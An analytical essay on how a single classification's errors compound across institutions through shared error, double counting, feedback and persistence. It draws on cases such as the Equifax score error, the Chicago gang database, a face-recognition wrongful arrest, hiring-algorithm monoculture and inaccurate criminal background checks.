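Credit bureaus collect people's borrowing histories and sell reports and scores based on them. A credit score is a conventional statistical score, and the error described here was an ordinary programming mistake, not a failure of machine learning. The case still shows what can happen when one organisation calculates a number for many others.

Between 17 March and 8 April 2022, a coding error at Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, changed how the company calculated some scores and affected some "credit attributes", which are summary figures drawn from a person's credit history. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that lenders received the wrong scores. Equifax publicly acknowledged the problem that August, and consumers sued around the same time.

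Four years later, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case, according to *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026). The settlement covers about 4 million people, and their lawyers called it "by far" the largest class-action settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The settlement needed a judge's approval, and Equifax denied any liability. The average is $25 a person before any legal fees, but only people with valid claims will share the money, so actual payments will depend on how many claim.

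The lenders bought the scores to make lending decisions, which is what the scores were for. A score can therefore do harm even when every recipient uses it as intended, because it may already be wrong when they receive it.

Equifax said that the error "did not impact any information in consumer credit reports". This limited the damage, but it also made the error harder for consumers to find. Someone who checked their credit report in those three weeks could have seen every loan and payment listed correctly. The right to dispute entries in a file does little to help when the mistake is in a calculation based on correct entries.

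The lender was no better placed to notice. Suppose it refuses applicants who score below 660, and an applicant whose correct score is 670 arrives with a score of 640. The lender would have no reason to suspect that 640 was wrong. Like the caseworker's note in the welfare example, its refusal can outlast a later correction of the score. Many errors would not affect the lender's decision, since a drop from 780 to 750 leaves the applicant well above the cut-off, and an error can also raise a score. The figure of 4 million is therefore the number of people with misreported scores, not the number who lost a loan.

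A company that sells AI scores has a commercial reason to record who bought which score and when, so it could trace who received a faulty batch. Vendors of AI hiring tools similarly supply employers with scores, and some rejected applicants have challenged them in court.

### A shared list

When agencies share a list of suspects, one agency can act on a label without contacting whoever assigned it. Two large lists, one in Chicago and one in the Netherlands, have become standard examples of harmful labelling by the state, though the labels on both came mainly from officials rather than an algorithm.

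Chicago police officers recorded people as gang members, chiefly when arresting them. In 2019, the city's Inspector General reported that more than 134,000 people had this label in their arrest records. Officers chose whom to label without an algorithm, and could base the decision on a tattoo, for instance, or on what the person had said. For more than 15,000 people, the records included neither a gang's name nor a reason for the label.

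The label was meant to help the police deal with gang violence, but more than 500 outside agencies could search for it. Immigration authorities searched for it more than 32,000 times in about ten years. They might use it to help decide whether to detain or deport someone, so a mistake could have consequences that the arresting officer never considered. The police did not notify the people they had labelled or let them contest the label. In a 2021 follow-up, the Inspector General found that the police had made too little progress on the reforms they had promised. In 2023, a civilian oversight commission voted to end the database.

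Staff at the Dutch tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud in a list called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud signalling facility), which eventually held the names of more than 270,000 people. Some of them couldn't get a payment plan for their tax debts, even though nobody had established that they had committed fraud. The authority shut the list down in 2020, and the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €3.7 million in 2022.

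FSV was a register and did not calculate anyone's risk. The tax authority used a separate, self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. The two are easy to confuse because both belong to the wider scandal over the authority's treatment of benefit claimants, but they need different remedies. Better testing of the model would not have removed an unfounded suspicion that an employee had typed into the register.

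In Chicago the label spread from one institution to hundreds of others, while much of the harm from FSV arose inside the tax authority, where staff who decided on payment plans relied on colleagues' suspicions. In both places, people who consulted the list could see that someone was on it, but often little about why. If an agency added an AI system's flags to such a list, they would look the same as an officer's first-hand observations, so readers couldn't tell which entries to doubt if the model turned out to be faulty.

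### Referral to the police

In a referral, the sender identifies one person and asks another institution to act. Companies have long reported suspected criminals to the police. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, such a report was based on a software match.

In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. An investigator at SunTrust bank posted surveillance photos on CrimeDex, an online network of police and corporate investigators. Another user, whose identity remains unclear, ran an image through face recognition software and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

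The Daily Record quotes the messages that followed. In March 2020 the bank's investigator wrote to the police in Montgomery County that someone had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that Williams was the suspect. The person and the software are unknown. About a week later the investigator told the police in the other two counties that the woman in their cases "was recognized" as Williams. These later emails did not mention the software, and neither did the Montgomery detective who applied for charges, although his department knew about it.

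Each department compared the photographs by eye and decided they showed the same woman. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, later pointed to visible differences in the nose, eyes and moles. Two of the departments also cited Williams's earlier convictions for cheque fraud. The bank's investigator had written that the identification came from comparing arrest photos with the surveillance images, so her criminal record probably supplied the photo that the software matched and then made the match look more believable. None of the officers reported checking where she was during the thefts.

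Williams faced 16 charges, 12 of them felonies. Guards at an army base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021, when she arrived with her daughter to deliver a food order. She spent six months in jail, partly because the three counties dropped their charges one after another. She lost her job, according to Yu and Wessler, and learned only years later that software had been involved. The ACLU says her case records have since been expunged.

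When asked about the case, police said they corroborate outside tips before seeking charges and that an independent judicial officer reviews every application. But that officer can only assess what the application contains. The Montgomery application did not mention face recognition, so the officer had no reason to ask how the search was done or who did it. The other two departments did not have this information either, though the ACLU argues that they should have asked for it.

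AI companies now have to decide when to report their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that human reviewers look at a conversation when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

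Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned an account after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Its staff considered telling the police but concluded that the case did not meet the company's threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. It later told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria.

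The Tumbler Ridge case is the strongest available argument against keeping such classifications private. The company had flagged the conversations and human reviewers had read them, but the police never had a chance to act. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it might have. The police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns and could have considered the conversations alongside what they already knew.

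But one case doesn't show where the threshold should be. A lower threshold would also send the police the names of people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing something they feared. To judge the rule, one would need to know how many banned accounts resembled this one and what their owners went on to do. The contents of a referral also matter, because an officer who receives only a name and the words "violent threat" has to guess whether to visit someone or do nothing. Including the conversation, the reviewers' reasoning and a frank statement of their doubts would give the officer a basis for deciding.

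### How context is lost

Many databases have a field that can hold "yes" or "no" and no field for a score. Suppose the welfare agency from the earlier example flags every claim that scores 0.80 or more, and later investigates all the flagged claims:

| Score | Claims flagged | Fraud found | Share that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
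| Above 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| All flagged claims | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

A recipient that received the flags before the investigation, in a field marked "fraud flag: yes", would have to treat all 1,000 people alike. At best it might know the average of 54%, which is far too high for someone who scored 0.81 and far too low for someone who scored 0.99.

The meaning of "yes" can also change without notice. If the agency lowers its threshold to 0.70, it might flag another 1,000 claims, of which only 100 are fraudulent. Then 640 of the 2,000 flags, or 32%, would be correct. The agency may have a good reason, such as having hired more caseworkers to check claims. But the recipient still sees "yes" and, unless the agency tells it about the new threshold, will give a much weaker flag the same weight as before.

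Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that companies increasingly feed the outputs of one AI system into another, and that different inputs can lead to the same output. An institution that receives only a "yes" can't tell whether it started as a score of 0.81 or 0.99. If the institution uses that "yes" in its own model, the new score may look precise but give no sign of the uncertainty in the old one.

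One possible response is to send an explanation with the output. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied how well explanations are preserved when several companies each supply part of a system. In their example of a hiring tool, one company provides software that reads text from scanned CVs, a second extracts the relevant details, a third rates the candidates, and a fourth sells employers a tool that recommends whom to hire. The fourth company may have to explain a rejection, but it can examine only its own model and depends on its suppliers to explain theirs.

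The study uses *local linear* explanations. A developer makes many small changes to an applicant's details, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's behaviour for applicants with similar details. The formula might show, for example, that another year of experience raises the score by 0.02. Because the developer can test only a limited number of changes, the formula always contains some error. The companies then multiply their formulas along the chain, as the chain rule in calculus multiplies rates of change, and this also combines the errors.

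For a chain of *d* models in a single line, the researchers proved a limit on the expected squared error of the final explanation, *E*₁:

*E*₁ ≤ *C*₃^(*d*−1) × *E*_*d* + *C*₄ × (1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2))

Here *E*_*d* is the error in the first supplier's explanation, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the explanations are. If *C*₃ is 2 and both *C*₄ and *E*_*d* are 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain whenever *C*₃ is greater than 1. A particular chain may fall below this upper limit, but the researchers also showed that no smaller upper limit would hold in every case.

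They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the combined explanation with one that a developer with access to the whole system could produce. The two agreed less as the chain became longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. They also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change their details to reverse the decision. The combined explanation consistently required a larger change. A rejected applicant who followed it would go in a somewhat wrong direction and have to do more than necessary.

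Hopkins and colleagues conclude that any kind of information passed along such a chain deserves care. Their evidence is narrower, because the theorem concerns one type of numerical explanation and the simulations did not involve real institutions or applicants. In the Williams case, the bank's investigator and the detective left out the crucial fact altogether, so a more accurate formula would not have helped.

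Text generated by a language model can also include claims that were never in the source. For example, a caseworker might ask a model to summarise a file containing the words "investigated for fraud, no finding". If the summary reads "history of fraud", the next reader sees a fluent statement in an official document, with no sign that a model wrote it.

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, the legal scholar Eldar Haber uses that phrase for the spread of such errors through professional work, and gives several examples. A White House health report in May 2025 cited sources that did not exist, probably because someone had used a generative AI tool. By March 2026, a public database listed 979 court cases involving AI-invented citations. Some hospitals have used transcription software that inserts words nobody spoke, which could put false information in a patient's record.

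Haber argues that these errors differ from ordinary human mistakes because many people use the same model. Two lawyers rarely misremember a case in the same way, but a model may invent the same precedent for both. Each may then take the other's document as confirmation. Similarly, if two agencies summarise a person's file with the same model, both summaries could contain the same mistake, and an employer who reads them would see two sources agreeing on it.

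The court cases are good evidence that invented text gets into official documents, but weaker evidence that it stays there and spreads, since a list of discovered errors includes only errors that somebody caught. Haber concedes that this makes the effect hard to prove and offers no method for measuring it. Most of the documented errors also concern legal or scientific sources, not people. A court can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but a landlord who reads "history of fraud" in an official summary has no comparable way to check it.

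## How one classification adds up across several decisions

*Compounding is* the growth in total harm to one person when several decisions rely on the same classification or on its consequences. For example, a wrong classification does more damage when an employer, a landlord and a bank all rely on it.

A system can make many errors without the harm compounding for any one person. Chien and colleagues quote the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters. In five days the software produced more than 900 alerts for a single stored image. If each alert concerned a different shopper, more than 900 people may have had one bad experience each, but the harm didn't compound as it would have if shop after shop had stopped the same person.

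It can happen through four mechanisms:

- *Shared error*: several institutions rely on the same output, or on systems that make the same mistakes.
- *Double counting*: an institution treats a copy of a classification as new evidence.
- *Feedback*: a classification leads to closer scrutiny, which produces records that seem to confirm it.
- *Persistence*: a classification, or a record of its effects, stays in use for years.

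### Shared error

Suppose ten institutions each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same output, the chance is one in ten, because they all wrongly refuse the same people.

The table shows what to expect if 10,000 qualified people each apply to all ten.

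| Wrongful refusals per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all ten share one output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,487 | 9,000 |
| One | 3,874 | 0 |
| Two | 1,937 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 702 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total number of refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The average is one wrongful refusal per person in both cases. An auditor who examined any one institution would find that it had wrongly refused about 1,000 of the 10,000, and couldn't tell which column described the whole system. The auditor would have to follow the same people from one institution to the next to find out.

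Most people do better with the shared output, since 9,000 of them are never wrongly refused. The other 1,000 bear all the errors. How much this matters depends on what the institutions are offering. Someone who needs one job loses little from a single refusal but a great deal from ten. If each institution offered a separate $50 discount, ten refusals would cost ten times as much as one.

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without such a sudden failure. A group of firms may make worse decisions overall after they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any single firm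 would otherwise use. If the shared algorithm underrates a strong candidate, every firm does too, whereas if the firms judged separately, one might notice a candidate another had missed.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term *outcome homogenisation* for the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. It proposed that outcomes become more homogeneous when decision-makers share components, such as training data or an underlying model. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results for models built on a shared foundation model were mixed because much depended on how developers adapted it.

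Organisations often use the same AI system, partly because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, few can afford to build their own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the example of Kyle Behm, who was turned down by employer after employer. He eventually learned that they had all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

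### How often automated decisions agree

Measuring homogenisation in real hiring requires results for the same applicants at several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. About 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. They played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics labelled applicants who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend", and the employer was then unlikely to consider them further.

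Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would fail all four. The researchers compared the results with what independence would predict from each position's actual rejection rate, and found more people failing everywhere than predicted, for every number of applications they examined. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed all ten, but this figure is less certain because it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

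Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies did not all use one vendor, and the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. This supports the idea that the common vendor caused the excess at pymetrics. However, the two datasets covered different jobs and countries, and the earlier one recorded calls from employers rather than test results.

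Because pymetrics could rerun its models, the researchers also examined what would have happened if people had applied more widely. The company scored 939 applicants against 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 models to bring their chance of failing every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

The study did not measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Some may have failed everywhere because they were unsuitable for all the jobs, so the results show homogeneous outcomes but not shared error in the strict sense.

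Bommasani and colleagues also show how an average can hide a problem from auditors. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators usually look for a ratio below 0.8. When the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of the positions with enough data.

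Studies of large language models, which many employers now use to read applications, measure error more directly, but they rely on tests and simulations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying from a different vendor may therefore give an employer less independence than it expects.

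The researchers then had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions and simulated firms that each interviewed their top-rated quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the CVs that got no interview may have been poor matches for the job.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer ones, all freely downloadable and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The study compared the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and be useful. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine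 of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. Further training raised the share of candidates excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Most of that increase probably reflects more accurate assessments. The further-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and job titles, so they more often rated the same candidates as weaker. But when the researchers gave otherwise identical candidates different graduation dates, those who appeared to be over 40 were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. Qualifications can't explain that gap. An employer that tested one model might find a modest bias against older applicants without learning that its competitors' models had the same bias.

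### Whether sharing leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom helped develop the theory of monoculture, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whatever algorithms the employers use. When employers share an algorithm and the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

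They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate comes last and stays jobless in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and the candidate stays jobless in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

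Kim and colleagues found some support for this view when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy. Applicants who found work were happier with their employers when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Some of the harm fell on employers, because the applicants whom human raters thought best were less likely to be hired when all firms shared one randomly chosen model.

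The objection is strong for jobs, but it depends on there being a fixed number of places. A bank can open an account for everyone who passes its checks, and a welfare agency has no quota of payments it must suspend. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would leave fewer people out if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. They consider this unrealistic for hiring because it would require extra jobs, but many decisions based on fraud flags work roughly this way. If ten banks share a wrong flag, the flagged customer can't open an account at any of them, and no other customer gains one as a result.

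Even with a fixed number of jobs, the same people could be rejected every time. If the shared algorithm never changes, whoever it ranks last this year will probably rank near the bottom next year too. But firms update and experiment with their algorithms, as Hedden and Raghavan note, so how long this lasts is an empirical question.

### Double counting

An institution can also harm someone by giving a single classification too much weight. The flag in the earlier example catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, in a population where 2% are true cases. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.

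1. Before any flag, the odds that a person is a true case are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. A true case is eight times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (80% divided by 10%), so the flag multiplies the odds by eight. They become 8 to 49, a probability of 8/57, or about 14%.
3. Suppose a second agency copies the flag into its own file. A caseworker sees both files, takes them for two separate findings and multiplies by eight again. The odds become 64 to 49, a probability of 64/113, or about 57%.

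The correct probability after the third step is still 14%. Once the first flag is known, the copy is equally likely to exist whether or not the person is a true case, so it should leave the odds unchanged. The caseworker has gone from thinking the person is probably not a true case to thinking they probably are, without any new evidence. A second copy, counted in the same way, would raise the caseworker's estimate to 91%.

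A second flag would justify the 57% if the second system made its errors independently of the first. In many cases, the two systems' errors are only partly independent. Suppose the second model uses much of the same data and flags 90% of the true cases that the first one flagged, but also 60% of the people the first one flagged wrongly. Its flag multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 14% to about 20%. To do this calculation, the caseworker would need to know how often the two systems make the same mistakes, and agencies seldom have that information.

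Kim and colleagues measured a similar problem among language models, which developers often use to mark other models' answers. They found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge that would have made the same mistake repeats it by marking the wrong answer as correct.

There is a plausible account of how this could happen across public agencies, but little measurement. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future welfare system in which software agents at several offices exchange risk assessments. One office labels a claimant "high risk" and sends the label on without the data behind it. Other offices use similar data and scoring rules, so they reach the same result and take it as confirmation. Part of the scenario is based on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud whose risk assessments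 could pass to other agencies. The paper presents the scenario as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

If each copy of a classification records its original source, a recipient can count copies from the same source only once. This avoids the simplest form of double counting, but the record wouldn't show that two differently named models had learned from the same data.

### Feedback

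Unlike double counting, which only makes the evidence appear to grow, feedback does add new records, but partly because the flag led someone to look for them.

A hypothetical welfare agency has two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 50 people in each group have made a mistake on their forms. The agency's model flags the first group, so caseworkers check 800 claims in that group and 200 in the other. If they catch every mistake in the claims they check, they will record about 40 mistakes in the flagged group and 10 in the other. Someone who reads only the totals will conclude that the flagged group makes four times as many mistakes. If the agency trains its next model on those totals, that model will direct even more checks to the same group.

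The agency can correct this error by dividing the number of mistakes by the number of checks, which gives 5% for both groups (40 out of 800 and 10 out of 200). This works because caseworkers in the example choose claims at random within each group. If they checked only the most suspicious claims, the rates might not be comparable, so the agency would need to reserve some checks for randomly chosen claims.

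Feedback can affect an individual in the same way. Suppose each review of an honest claimant's paperwork has a 5% chance of finding a minor irregularity. If a fraud flag leads the agency to review that claimant ten times instead of once, the chance of finding at least one irregularity rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the reviews are independent. A later reader may see a fraud flag followed by an irregularity and conclude that the flag was right.

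The best-known research on this mechanism concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied one such algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to areas that already had many recorded drug offences, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model in which each crime a patrol discovers makes another patrol there more likely. If one of two neighbourhoods had a slightly higher crime rate, it could eventually receive nearly all the patrols. Including crimes reported by residents weakened this feedback loop but didn't remove it. One remedy was to give less weight to crimes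 discovered in places where police were very likely to go anyway.

These were simulations and mathematical models, so they show how a loop can arise but not how strong it is in a real city. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial composition of arrests between patrols directed by an algorithm and patrols directed by human analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped found the company that sold the software. The analysts also used police records, so a similar loop could have affected their patrols, which limits the comparison.

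Later work showed that removing officers' own discoveries from the data may not be enough. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, used survey data from Bogotá to simulate a system trained only on victims' reports. Because victims in some districts report fewer crimes, the system sent too few patrols to those districts and too many to others. This bias comes from the original records and would exist even without feedback. An agency that finds lopsided results therefore has to determine whether its own scrutiny or the original data caused them.

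### Persistence over time

A classification that lasts longer has more chances to do harm. If employers or landlords consult a person's record twice a year, a wrong entry that stays for five years can affect ten decisions. If the entry were deleted after six months, it could affect only one.

Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. This saved applicants time, but someone who played badly because they were ill or distracted could not retake the test for nearly a year. The same poor results could count against them in many applications, even if the employers used different models.

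The effects of a classification can outlast the classification, as a loan refusal could after the Equifax error. A refusal can also change a person's circumstances. Someone who loses a job offer because of a wrong flag may have a gap in employment a year later, and the next employer may hold that gap against them without seeing the flag. Correcting the flag doesn't remove the gap, because the person really was out of work.

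The longer a flag stays on record, the more institutions can copy it and the more reviews it can trigger. An expiry date would limit both, but it would also delete correct warnings. A bank that deleted every fraud flag after six months would lose track of some real fraudsters.

### Cascading bias and compounding injustice

Chien and colleagues found signs of these mechanisms in several of the legal actions they studied. They use the term *cascading algorithmic bias* for discrimination that passes from one score into others that use it as an input. Credit scores are their main example, because insurers, employers and landlords may all use them, directly or as part of another score.

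Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, over its use of credit histories. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers were more likely to have poor credit histories, so a tenant score based partly on credit put them at a disadvantage in housing too. They also argued that the score ignored vouchers, under which a public body guarantees payment. This second argument concerns the score's validity, since a tenant's past debts are a weaker predictor of unpaid rent when somebody else is paying. The case ended in 2024 with a settlement of $2.28 million and changes to the screening of voucher holders.

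The settlement doesn't show how much of the disadvantage came from the credit score and how much SafeRent's own method added. Chien and colleagues say investigators lack tools for tracing bias through such a chain, which they list as a research gap. Their 15 cases show that plaintiffs and regulators have to deal with the problem, but not how common or large it is.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that institutions have a moral reason to avoid making an earlier injustice worse. This reason applies even when every score in the chain is accurate. Suppose an insurer correctly finds that victims of domestic violence are more likely to be injured again, and charges them higher premiums. The insurer is using the effects of a wrong as its reason to charge the victims more. Hellman holds that this counts against the decision, although other considerations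 can outweigh it.

One objection is that the argument gives too much importance to the cause of a disadvantage. Two people might have the same low credit score, one because of past discrimination and the other because of an illness. They present the same risk to the lender and may need the loan equally. It seems odd that the lender should have a stronger reason to help the first, especially if it had no part in the discrimination. A defender of Hellman could reply that need gives both people a claim and that injustice gives the first person an additional one. But a lender who sees only a score can rarely tell why it is low.

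The argument also doesn't cover every case of compounding. If a fraud model wrongly flags a claimant and no one is at fault, the error may not be an injustice, at least until the agency learns of it and refuses to correct it. The claimant can still lose a bank account and a flat because of the error.

### An experiment with conflicting scores

Harm compounds only if later decision-makers act on the classifications they receive. A field experiment in university admissions suggests that they don't always do so (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission with similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two.

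Each model scored applicants from one to ten, and the two scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model had produced it. If the officers simply followed the scores, applicants whose higher score was shown should have done noticeably better.

Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, and the researchers found no clear effect among applicants with high scores.

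The result is good evidence against the assumption that an expert's decision mechanically follows a score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference at all. The experiment could rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in question were admitted, so an increase of one point would have raised their chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

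Lee and colleagues also can't say why the officers were not swayed. The officers may have largely ignored the scores, or used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The university encouraged independent judgement by presenting the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, setting no cut-off, and having experienced staff read the essays and recommendations. If an employer never opens the applications its software rejects, its staff can't exercise that judgement on them.

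Studies in other settings have had different results. Lee and colleagues cite research on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences, although judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. An experiment with a risk score used before criminal trials found little overall effect on judges' decisions.

The admissions experiment tested one decision at one institution, and both scores came from models the researchers considered equally defensible. It did not test a false accusation or a label that several institutions had copied.

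## Errors and deleted records in criminal background checks

Researchers can measure how criminal records change when companies copy them, because the official version still exists for comparison. The sociologist Sarah Lageson and the criminologist Robert Stewart did this for 101 people in New Jersey and published the results in the journal *Criminology* in 2024.

In *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, Accurso describes a study of people referred by legal aid organisations. All had at least one past criminal charge, and most had a conviction. For each person, the researchers obtained the official state report, a background check from a company regulated under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and a report from an unregulated "people search" website. They used the state report as the standard because New Jersey ties it to fingerprints. They also reviewed the records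 with participants in interviews, partly because state files sometimes lack the outcome of a case.

Lageson and Stewart compared the reports charge by charge. They counted a charge as a false positive if it appeared on a private report but not on the state report, and as an omission if it appeared on the state report but not on a private one. In the data published in *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Stewart and Lageson, 2022), they also sorted outcomes into convicted, acquitted or dismissed, and unknown.

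| | Regulated check | People search website |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| Participants with at least one omission | 90% | 92% |
| State charges missing, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Charges reported that were not on the state report | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 73% |

CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024) cites 74% as the share of reported charges that had no match in state records. That figure appears to describe only the website. The regulated company had a smaller share of unmatched charges, although more of its reports contained at least one false positive.

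The false charges were unevenly spread. One man's state report listed two drug convictions, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated check added 78 charges, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. He accounts for about a sixth of the regulated company's false positives, so the share of people affected is a better guide to a typical participant's experience than the share of charges.

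Even if the researchers had drawn their sample of 101 people at random, it is small enough that the true figure behind the 60% could lie between about 50% and 70%. People may also go to legal aid because their records have caused trouble. The participants averaged 13 charges each on their state reports, so they had many more chances of an error than someone with one dismissed case. The researchers tested only one private source of each kind, and another company might do better or worse.

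The comparison with state records has weaknesses too. If the state's own file was wrong, a correct private report would be counted as an error. A private report might also be marked wrong for listing a genuine charge from another state, which a New Jersey report need not include. Some omissions were probably lawful because the Act sets a seven-year limit on reporting charges without a conviction. Everyone in the sample had been in trouble with the law at some point, so the study can't measure how often people with no record are given someone else's record.

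Lageson (2022), in *Multi-level Analyses of Accuracy and Error in Digital Criminal Record Data*, describes what appears to be the wider project behind this sample. The project covered 178 people in Minnesota and New Jersey, whose state reports listed 4,874 events such as arrests and charges. Other sources listed 3,368 events that were missing from the state reports. Those sources included online galleries of police photographs as well as background checks, so the total is weak evidence about the accuracy of any one company.

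### Other people's crimes

Private companies usually attach a record to a person by comparing names, aliases and birth dates. In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, Stewart said the companies "end up lumping people together who are not the same person". One participant in the study had used an alias similar to that of a man with a very long record, and that man's charges appeared on the participant's background checks for decades.

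Even an exact match on name and birth date can identify the wrong person. Suppose 2,000 Americans share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. Each has about a 10% chance of sharing a full birth date with another. If a third of the 2,000 have criminal records, the chance of sharing both details with someone who has a record is about 3.6%. The risk is greater for people with common surnames, and the CFPB has warned that Hispanic, Black and Asian Americans are at greater risk because surnames in those groups are less varied.

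Matching records on extra personal details reduces the risk of error but doesn't remove it. Accurso describes a participant whose only offence was a misdemeanour assault in 1990. The regulated check the researchers obtained on him listed 11 charges, seven of them for drug trafficking and none for assault. He had worked for one company for almost 30 years when it began checking existing staff and fired him. He then lost another job because a check showed a conviction for assaulting a police officer in another state. The man who had committed that assault shared his name, his birthday and three of the last four digits of his social security number.

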